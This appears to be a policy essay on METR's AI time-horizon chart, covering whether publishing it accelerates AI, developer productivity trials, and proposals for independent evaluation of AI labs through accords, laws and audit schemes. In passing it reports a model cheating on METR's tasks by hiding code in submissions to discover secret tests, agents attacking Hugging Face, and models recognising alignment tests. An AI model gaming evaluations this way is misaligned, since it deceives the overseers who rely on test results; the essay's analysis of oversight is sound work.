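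Most of this supports METR, though the last row is less favourable than the others. Altman's remark was a forecast, and the data from OpenAI and Google described work that models had already done, so neither was a target. But a lab that regularly reports results in a form comparable with METR's chart has taken a step towards using that chart to manage its work. Labs also seldom publish their roadmaps or discuss their requests to outside researchers, so some of the signs could exist without outsiders knowing.

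The list can also reveal only a large effect, because the researcher asked what the world would look like if investment in self-improving AI were the *primary* result of METR's work. If the chart had brought capabilities forward by a week, businesses would still choose suppliers for other reasons and no roadmap would mention METR. The absence of these signs is therefore as consistent with the small effect in the earlier calculation as with no effect.

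A lab employee in the same discussion denied that the chart guided the lab's work. The employee said that outsiders exaggerate how much labs care about benchmarks. Labs are now businesses worth billions with hundreds of millions of users, the employee argued, and ordinary users don't know or care about benchmark results when they choose a model. According to the employee, the lab had reasons to work on long tasks, and on AI research in particular, but METR's benchmark had "nothing to do with it".

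This contradicts Roose, who wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". Roose gives no example of a decision that either company made for that reason. The employee has an interest in denying it, because training for a test is embarrassing, and the remark about ordinary users doesn't apply to investors or to large businesses that compare suppliers carefully. Still, the employee's explanation fits the evidence better. A lab that sells coding agents and wants to automate its own research would work on long software tasks even if METR had never existed. The forum user who raised the worry also assumed that labs run similar tests internally.

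Later events have weakened one part of the METR researcher's reply. The researcher wrote that METR was unlikely to push models past a near-term danger threshold because more capable agents had misbehaved, and especially sought power, somewhat less than expected. Since then, GPT-5.6 Sol has cheated and OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. Neither incident suggests that the chart sped up capability work. But the researcher had counted on good behaviour as a margin of safety in case it did, and that margin now looks smaller.

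## Who uses capability measures to reduce risk, and could they be published differently?

Even if METR's chart makes new capabilities arrive a few days sooner, METR could still be right to publish it if people who want to reduce the risks can make good use of it. People close to METR made this argument before the chart existed.

### The case for informing outsiders

In the summer of 2023, METR was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who led the Center, wanted the team to publish more of what it knew about AI agents. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argues that publishing evaluation tasks, results and descriptions of agents' weaknesses makes powerful AI less dangerous, even if it also attracts investment.

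Christiano thought that much of the danger from AI comes from underestimating it. A lab that underestimates its models will spend too little on security, because the case for spending depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. Its staff may also trust a safeguard that the model can already defeat, for example because they wrongly believe the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments react mainly to dangerous capabilities, so a delay in learning about those capabilities will delay their response.

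People who work with the models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do. Christiano therefore expected published capability measures to inform mostly people outside the field and to have the least effect on those driving progress. Labs were also scaling up so fast that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so a little more enthusiasm would speed them up less than it once had.

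Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger than the costs of acceleration. Part of the reasoning is that faster progress now can slow progress later, because labs use up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose that speeding up AI by one day returns r days later on, and that a later day is worth v times as much for safety, since researchers will then have more dangerous systems to study. The net effect, measured in today's days, is

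rv − 1

For work that improves agents, Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and v about 2, which gives zero. He was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, so the result could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

This part of the argument is weaker now than in 2023. Christiano thought r was well below zero for more and better computing hardware, and much of the investment in AI in 2026 pays for chips and data centres. He also expected that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, meaning cheating on whatever measures their success. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The case for informing outsiders doesn't depend on agents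 being safe, though, because outsiders have more reason to want to know about agents if they are more dangerous than Christiano thought.

The METR researcher who defended the chart in a forum discussion likewise wanted the public to know what labs already believe. The researcher thought METR could also help people use the information by talking to policymakers and helping companies write their safety policies.

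David Rein told AXRP that METR would love to make good forecasts but finds them very hard, and that it puts a lot of its work into establishing how capable AI is now, which even its own staff disagree about. Rein's rule of thumb was to become much more concerned once time horizons reached about 40 hours, because labs might then be able to hand weeks of work to AI and speed up their research. The best models reached roughly that level by November 2026, around the time METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. Someone outside the labs who followed Rein's rule would have become alarmed at about the right time.

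### Who has acted on the figures?

Official documents cite capability measures quite often, but a citation shows only that someone read the figure. Better evidence of influence would be a rule that takes effect at a measured level of capability, or an official's account of what the government would have done without the measurement. Clear examples of either are hard to find for time horizons.

The citation with the widest official backing is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the report cites the seven-month doubling time for software tasks and projects that AI could complete tasks lasting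 several hours by 2027. Claude Opus 4.5 had already completed tasks of that length at 50% reliability in December 2025, although its time horizon at 80% reliability was much shorter. Governments that relied on the projection would have expected slower progress than METR's newer data suggested. As Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it gives no direct evidence that the figure changed a policy.

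Governments can also use such figures to argue for going faster. In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which presents AI as a source of growth that will benefit some countries much more than others. It uses Epoch AI's data on training compute and costs, and includes "the accelerating capabilities of AI" among its leading indicators. Christiano argued that governments respond to capabilities, but they may respond by trying to win a race.

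The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to a documented case of using capability measures to reduce risk. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, applies the time-horizon method to cyberattacks. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI tracks the rate to help governments prepare. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses, including recently on how to use AI to find security flaws.

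AISI made these measurements itself, but it had an independent check in METR's public data, from which it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, also at 80% reliability. The check was useful because AISI's own trend depended on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two newest models had solved nearly all of them. Even here, nobody has shown that the Centre would have given different advice without the trend. The Centre could have learned that the models were good at finding flaws from the flaws they discovered.

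Labs' safety policies depend on capability measures more directly, since many of them tie safeguards to particular levels of capability. In a request for research proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) warned that such if-then commitments need accurate evaluations to work. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol addressed one of these levels, the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, and METR did not believe the model met it.

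That finding gave OpenAI no reason to change its plans. To learn whether a threshold affects a lab's decisions, outsiders would need a case in which an evaluator found that a model had crossed it and the lab then did something it would otherwise have avoided. METR's finding that Anthropic might have crossed its early warning threshold could become such a case, but a month later it was too soon to know.

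### The trial in which AI slowed people down

In July 2025, four months after it introduced the time horizon, METR published a contrasting result. Joel Becker and colleagues had run a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

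Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had saved them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. One of the models they used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had set the record of about 50 minutes in METR's first paper on time horizons.

METR had a reason to play down the slowdown. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that people were unprepared, and a headline about a slowdown might encourage readers to dismiss AI altogether. METR considered emphasising the developers' misjudgement instead, for which it had stronger statistical evidence (METR, 2025). It put the slowdown in the title of the main graph, partly because its staff might be the ones who were wrong about AI. METR also regretted not being clearer about the limits of its time horizons, since many readers had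 taken them to cover all kinds of work.

The slowdown did not last. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found signs of a speedup but considered the data very weak evidence of its size, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

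Suppose AI halves the time needed for 30 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 70, so it saves 15% of the total time. If developers withhold 20 of those 30 tasks from the study, the researchers see only 80 tasks and measure a saving of about 6%.

METR then tried other methods. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher used records of seven colleagues' work to estimate how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor dataset.

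| Study | People | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, February to June 2025 | 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, as a soft upper limit |
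| Survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median of 1.4 to 2 times the value and 3 times the speed, by their own estimate |

The survey's respondents thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The survey and the trial covered different people and asked different questions, but the contrast is a reason to discount self-reported gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

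METR's figures have helped sceptics as well as enthusiasts. The trial gave sceptics one of their best pieces of evidence, and METR published it despite its own worries. Its willingness to publish a reassuring result should make its alarming ones more believable. The trial also made METR's staff more careful about their own chart. Rein said he would have been more confident in the 40-hour rule before the trial.

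The funding argument works only if investors respond to METR's encouraging results and not to its discouraging ones, and nobody has shown that they do. Critics of the chart can reply that investors ignored the trial, and spending on AI infrastructure did keep growing after July 2025. But if investors pay attention only to figures that support what they already want to do, the chart probably didn't change their minds either.

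### Other ways to publish

To discourage a race, METR doesn't publish a leaderboard or colour the points on its chart by company. The researcher who defended the chart also mentioned more drastic options, such as releasing figures less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of them appealing for now. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Option | Cost to public knowledge | Cost to the evaluator's credibility | Cost to relations with labs |
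|---|---|---|---|
| Publish as soon as the figure is ready | Small, but readers may take a rough estimate too literally | Has to correct mistakes in public | A lab may resent a poor figure close to a launch |
| Delay | Readers get figures that are out of date | May seem to be hiding news | Small, since many labs would welcome it |
| Report only ranges or threshold crossings | Less warning before a crossing | Readers have to trust a judgement they can't easily check | More conflict over each finding |
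| Tell governments first | The public and most legislators learn later | May seem too close to a government | Labs may fear sudden regulation |
| Work on safety measures instead | Less is known about how fast AI is improving | Harder to show that a result is right | The evaluator needs much more access |

A delay would mostly affect the wrong people, because legislators and journalists have fewer other sources. If the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month-old figure is about 44% too low. Investors with contacts at the labs and companies that use the models heavily would know it was too low. Other people would also publish their own estimates in the meantime, as Naam did by converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. METR similarly says it writes short summaries of its own papers because people who know less about the work would otherwise write them.

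Publishing a range has fewer drawbacks, and METR has done it well. It reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, and judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Readers could see that even the top of the range was less than six hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR endorsed no estimate. Even when it discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. To judge whether the model had reached OpenAI's threshold, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so readers could check less of its reasoning than they could with an ordinary time horizon.

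If METR published only threshold crossings, labs would have fewer small differences to advertise. A crossing could also trigger action. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI proposal, would have all leading developers pause certain work whenever one of them discovered sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume once they had adequate precautions. But an evaluator would have to decide how sure to be before announcing a crossing. With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours, with a lower limit of 5 hours. If an evaluator waited until the lower limit passed a threshold, and the uncertainty stayed proportionally the same, its warning would come log₂(11.3/5) = 1.18 doublings late, or about four months at the recent pace.

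Thresholds also wouldn't hide the trend from investors. Going from 10 hours to 40 is two doublings, so anyone who knew when models passed each threshold could halve the time between the dates to get the doubling time. Each announcement would also matter more to the lab, which would have more reason to dispute it or withhold the evidence.

Telling governments first makes most sense when the details could help an attacker. AISI had its 4.7-month estimate in February and published it about three months later. It began testing models in November 2023 and later published its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which aims to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding. A short head start gives officials time to prepare, but if it lasts too long the public can't judge whether they are preparing. There is little security reason for a long delay when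 the figure is a general one about released software agents.

Fi-le would rather evaluators focused on measures that show what labs should improve. For example, a test of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning gives labs a reason to make it easier to monitor, and a lab that competes on that score may make its models safer. METR has moved in this direction with its tests of labs' monitoring systems and its proposals for assessing alignment and control.

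Training a model to do well on a test is a more serious problem for safety measures than for capability measures, because it makes the model look safer than it is, and people may take too few precautions. With a capability test, it makes the model look more powerful than it is, and people may take too many. Models can also often recognise tests of alignment. In its early 2026 assessment of four labs, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' propensities and relied more on real incidents, many of which it knew about only because the labs had told it.

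Evaluators who assess safety also need to measure capabilities. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which included hacking METR's own infrastructure, to conclude that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment. METR could publish less of this work, but readers would then have to trust its safety conclusions without seeing an important part of the evidence.

### When publishing does more good than harm

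Suppose the chart brings capabilities forward by four days and has some chance of leading a government to prepare for dangerous AI 60 days earlier. If a day of earlier preparation is worth as much as a day's delay in AI progress, publishing is worthwhile when that chance is above 4/60, or about 7%. If a day of preparation is worth only a tenth as much, the chance has to be above 67%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that whether publishing is worthwhile depends much more on what governments do with the information than on extra investment bringing capabilities forward by a few days.

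Publishing does more good than harm only if the chart's effect on investors is also that small, and it might be larger if AI research were about to become self-sustaining. METR could learn more about how close the industry is to that point from its work inside labs. If it found that the industry was that close, it would have good reason to delay or withhold some figures.

The figures also have to be accurate enough to act on, which is getting harder as models become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. And people outside the labs have to use the figures to prepare. AISI's work shows how a government can do this, but there is still little evidence that time horizons have changed any particular decision. If most governments instead treat fast progress as a race they must win, publishing could increase the danger even if it attracted no extra investment.

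## What would make evaluation depend less on the labs' goodwill?

Labs that invite evaluators usually choose them, sometimes pay them, decide what they see and can end the evaluation at any time. A pledge, law or bill may take only one of these decisions away from a lab, so to judge how much it would change, it helps to ask who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what access the evaluator can count on, and what happens if the lab refuses.

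### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord therefore covers xAI, which did not take part in METR's exercise earlier that year.

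Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive all their reports. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the accord's text, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, an evaluator could truthfully report that a weak control was operating as intended.

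The company also picks the evaluator. The reported terms don't specify who pays, set a minimum level of access or require anyone to publish the findings. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories agreed that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. Amodei calls the accord only "a start" in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

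*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A lab could comply by hiring the most lenient firm available. But from January, journalists and legislators can ask each company who its auditor is, and it will be awkward not to have one.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits must be mandatory and independent. The accord signed two weeks later did little to address these arguments.

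### What the law already requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but a lab that involved none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

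SB 53 makes some voluntary promises harder to drop. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and one that materially changes the framework has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework, it could still end the access, but it would have to publish the change and explain it. The publicity would matter more than the fine, since $1 million is half a percent of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in its evaluation work with Accenture.

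Other governments are watching how California applies the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices will have consequences well outside the state. New York has already followed with its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53, and it likewise requires labs to describe their use of outside assessors but not to hire any. New York gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

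The European Union's AI Act goes further by obliging companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce the largest risks. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories commit to having both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. A lab may skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It may also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none.

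After releasing a model, signatories of the code have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and its chains of thought. In 2024, evaluators had to negotiate such access with each lab. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign.

The lab still chooses who tests its model before release. But Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever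 is higher. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, the annualised revenue Anthropic disclosed earlier in 2026, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion. METR already advises the Commission's AI Office under a contract, so its staff could in principle examine a lab that had never invited them.

This power has a gap for internal models, the ones METR most wants to examine. The Act covers models that a company places on the European market. Its recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A lab's best research model might therefore stay outside the law for months.

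### Bills in Congress and the states

Three bills before Congress would go further than any of this. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, which included independent audits but would have replaced the "patchwork" of state rules with uniform national ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version drops the plan to replace state rules. It has no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the original's Republican sponsor, has not formally joined it.

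Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. In September Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. Independent verification organisations would do the testing under both MONITOR and FRONTIER.

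The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside the companies, testing models against government standards before internal use as well as before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

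Under a licensing law like MONITOR, a lab that refused an evaluator could not sell its model, a far heavier consequence than any fine in California. But approval for release gives the government little power over a model the company never intends to sell. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use closes that gap, and is its main advantage for evaluators who worry about what labs do with their own models.

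Its main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the best models' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that period, from a week's work to more than half a year's. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but would find it harder to know when to use it without evaluators inside the companies. The bill will also lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again.

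Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's own draft bill, under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each lab and its models at intervals. The lab could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found certain kinds of imminent risk, such as a model evading its developer's control, would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

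That reporting duty would change METR's position more than the rule on payment would. OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but no lab could lawfully contract out of a duty to report to the government. But the duty would apply only to the worst findings. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. METR's finding that Anthropic might have crossed an early warning threshold would probably not qualify. Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

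A state may be the first to require independent evaluation. In July, the Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The requirement is part of an economic development bill, but the House version doesn't include it. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it lapses unless the chambers agree on a version and pass it by 5 January. In California, the proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

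### Levels of assurance

A law that requires an "audit" achieves little unless someone defines the word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word.

| Level | What it involves | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best practice of January 2026, with heavy reliance on what the company supplies | All frontier developers, as a baseline |
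| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a view of the whole company | The most advanced developers, in the near term |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Nobody yet, because the methods do not exist |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet, for the same reason |

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 looks like a move from the first level towards the second, though it covered only one question and relied on records Anthropic offered. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see, among other things, how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic dropped that check halfway through METR's assessment, and METR had no standard to cite in objecting.

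Under the proposal, findings would expire automatically once their main assumptions stopped holding, because models change so quickly. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They could publish a redacted report, but the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the full one. Under that rule, someone with power over Anthropic might have read the evidence that the company refused to give Liam Byrne's committee.

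Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American accounting firms since the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the board found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many of these audits for looking risky. No comparable figure exists for AI evaluations, because nobody inspects them. AI evaluators have also barely begun to agree on what counts as good evidence, which accountants have had a century to do.

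### Who should choose and pay?

A lab can pay for its own evaluation without gaining much influence over it if it can't choose the evaluator or withhold payment. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported far more honestly under a scheme that assigned them to firms, paid them from pooled fees and checked their work. AI companies could pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, which a public body could use to hire evaluators and assign them to labs. If five companies each paid the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture, the fund would have $1 billion a year, about 14 times what METR raised in six months of 2026.

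Assigning evaluators is the harder part, because most of the few qualified teams specialise and a lottery would often give a biological question to a team that knows about cyberattacks. A public body could instead assign teams by speciality and rotate them. A lab could object to a conflict of interest but not propose a replacement.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and the ratings were badly inflated. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study having a public board assign the agencies instead. The Commission published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system. The financial industry resisted the change, and AI labs would probably resist having evaluators assigned to them just as firmly.

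Registration alone could make matters worse. If labs can choose and pay their registered evaluators, evaluators can compete by being easy to work with. Banks chose their regulators in a similar way. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it from one federal supervisor to another, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

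### Pressure without a mandate

Governments could require labs to publish every request they refuse from an accredited evaluator, with a reason. This would take very little effort, and labs could no longer withdraw from evaluation without saying so, which makes missing reports hard to interpret. Labs could still refuse, so the requirement would work only if somebody reacted to the refusals. Publishing the requests would also let readers recognise unreasonable ones, which addresses the objection labs might raise that evaluators could flood them with such requests.

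Evaluators also need protection when they test released models without the lab's permission. Labs' terms of use typically forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and researchers who try may lose their accounts or face legal threats. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked labs to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Signatories of the European code have made a similar promise to the evaluators they give access to after release. Brundage and colleagues want such protection to depend on following good practice, so that it does not excuse real harm. This protection would make outside testing safer for evaluators, but it would not give them access to models that a lab has not released.

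Large customers can demand evaluation without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health care and defence. This gives a lab a strong reason to cooperate as long as the government would otherwise buy from someone else. Once a ministry has built its work around one lab's models, its threat to switch becomes less believable.

Insurers have an interest in knowing how risky a lab is, because they pay when something goes wrong. Some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require labs that sell to them to have explicit cover. An insurer that couldn't exclude the risk would want an evaluator's report before it set a premium. But it cares only about losses up to the policy limit. Suppose a lab has one chance in a thousand each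 year of causing $100 billion of damage, and is insured for $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, of which the insurer would bear $1 million, so it would pay for about a hundredth of the evaluation that society would find worthwhile.

Investors also tend to discount catastrophic risk. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who buy shares after reading that are unlikely to insist on evaluators because they fear a catastrophe. Lawsuits and lost customers may worry them enough to do so, but that would help more with ordinary failures than with the dangers METR studies.

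### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks. The examiners can legally examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The office can fine a bank, remove its executives and order it to stop a practice. Banks fund the examinations through compulsory fees, but they can't pick the examiners or send them away.

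| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | What Anthropic allows, close to that of its own risk staff | METR can say so publicly |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | Left open | Left open | The company breaks a promise |
| Tester under the EU code | The company | Left open | Adequate for the tests | The Commission may investigate |
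| Expert under Article 92 | European Commission | European Commission | The model, including source code | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| US bank examiner | The regulator | Banks, through compulsory fees | All books and records, testimony under oath | Fines, orders, removal of executives |

METR can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank may not disclose the rating it receives, so depositors have to trust the regulator to act on what it knows. If an evaluator gained an examiner's powers but accepted the same confidentiality, the public might know less than it does now.

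Evaluators who work inside a company can still miss what matters. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its London office, although the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at the bank, compared with the six people METR has at Anthropic. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important data about the portfolio out of its reports, and that examiners had not followed up on breaches of risk limits that the reports did show.

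Examiners can also come to share the bank's point of view. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks, sought consensus and were afraid to speak up. Three years later, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs who had concluded that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to soften that finding, and she released secret recordings of their meetings. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether Goldman's policy was adequate.

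Better evidence comes from American state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treat the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners. The paper attributed the gap partly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

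METR's critics concentrate on friendships and future jobs, but an evaluator might also go easy on a lab because the evaluator is short of staff or shares the lab's view of what is at stake. If METR's staff would rather have a careful company in the lead than a careless one, and they consider Anthropic careful, they have a reason to go easy on it that would not show up on a disclosure form. Rotation is a partial remedy. The Comptroller of the Currency moves the head of each large bank's examination team after about five years, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. An embedded evaluator could adopt both rules now without anyone's permission.

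Giving a supervisor powers doesn't help if it hesitates to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. They had found many of the bank's weaknesses and had the authority to force changes, but they moved too slowly, and an AI regulator would have less time to act.

### Objections to compulsion

The practical difficulty with mandatory audits is a shortage of evaluators. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want such audits. If ten companies each needed two teams of six, they would need 120 evaluators in total, more than three times METR's staff. A law that took effect now would mostly create work for firms with little experience. But the shortage is partly a result of voluntary access, because few people train for a job that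 depends on an invitation from the labs. A law could start with the four or five most advanced labs and expand as the field grows, and teams from different organisations could work together, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

Compulsory audits also tend to become routine. Once a checklist satisfies the regulator, a lab may be less willing to allow more, and the evaluator's best people may leave. METR's most useful findings came from questions that no checklist would have included, such as whether Anthropic's staff survey could support its conclusion. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the evaluator's rights, such as access to records and staff, and letting the evaluator choose the questions.

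Labs can fairly object that every additional evaluator could leak their secrets. METR had two near-misses in 2026, and a compulsory scheme would give many more people access to several labs' methods, even if they all worked on the labs' own equipment. Countries already tolerate a similar risk in bank supervision, where examiners routinely see the positions of competing banks and face criminal penalties if they reveal them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, though, because stolen details of how to train a better model might do more lasting damage than a bank's leaked trades.

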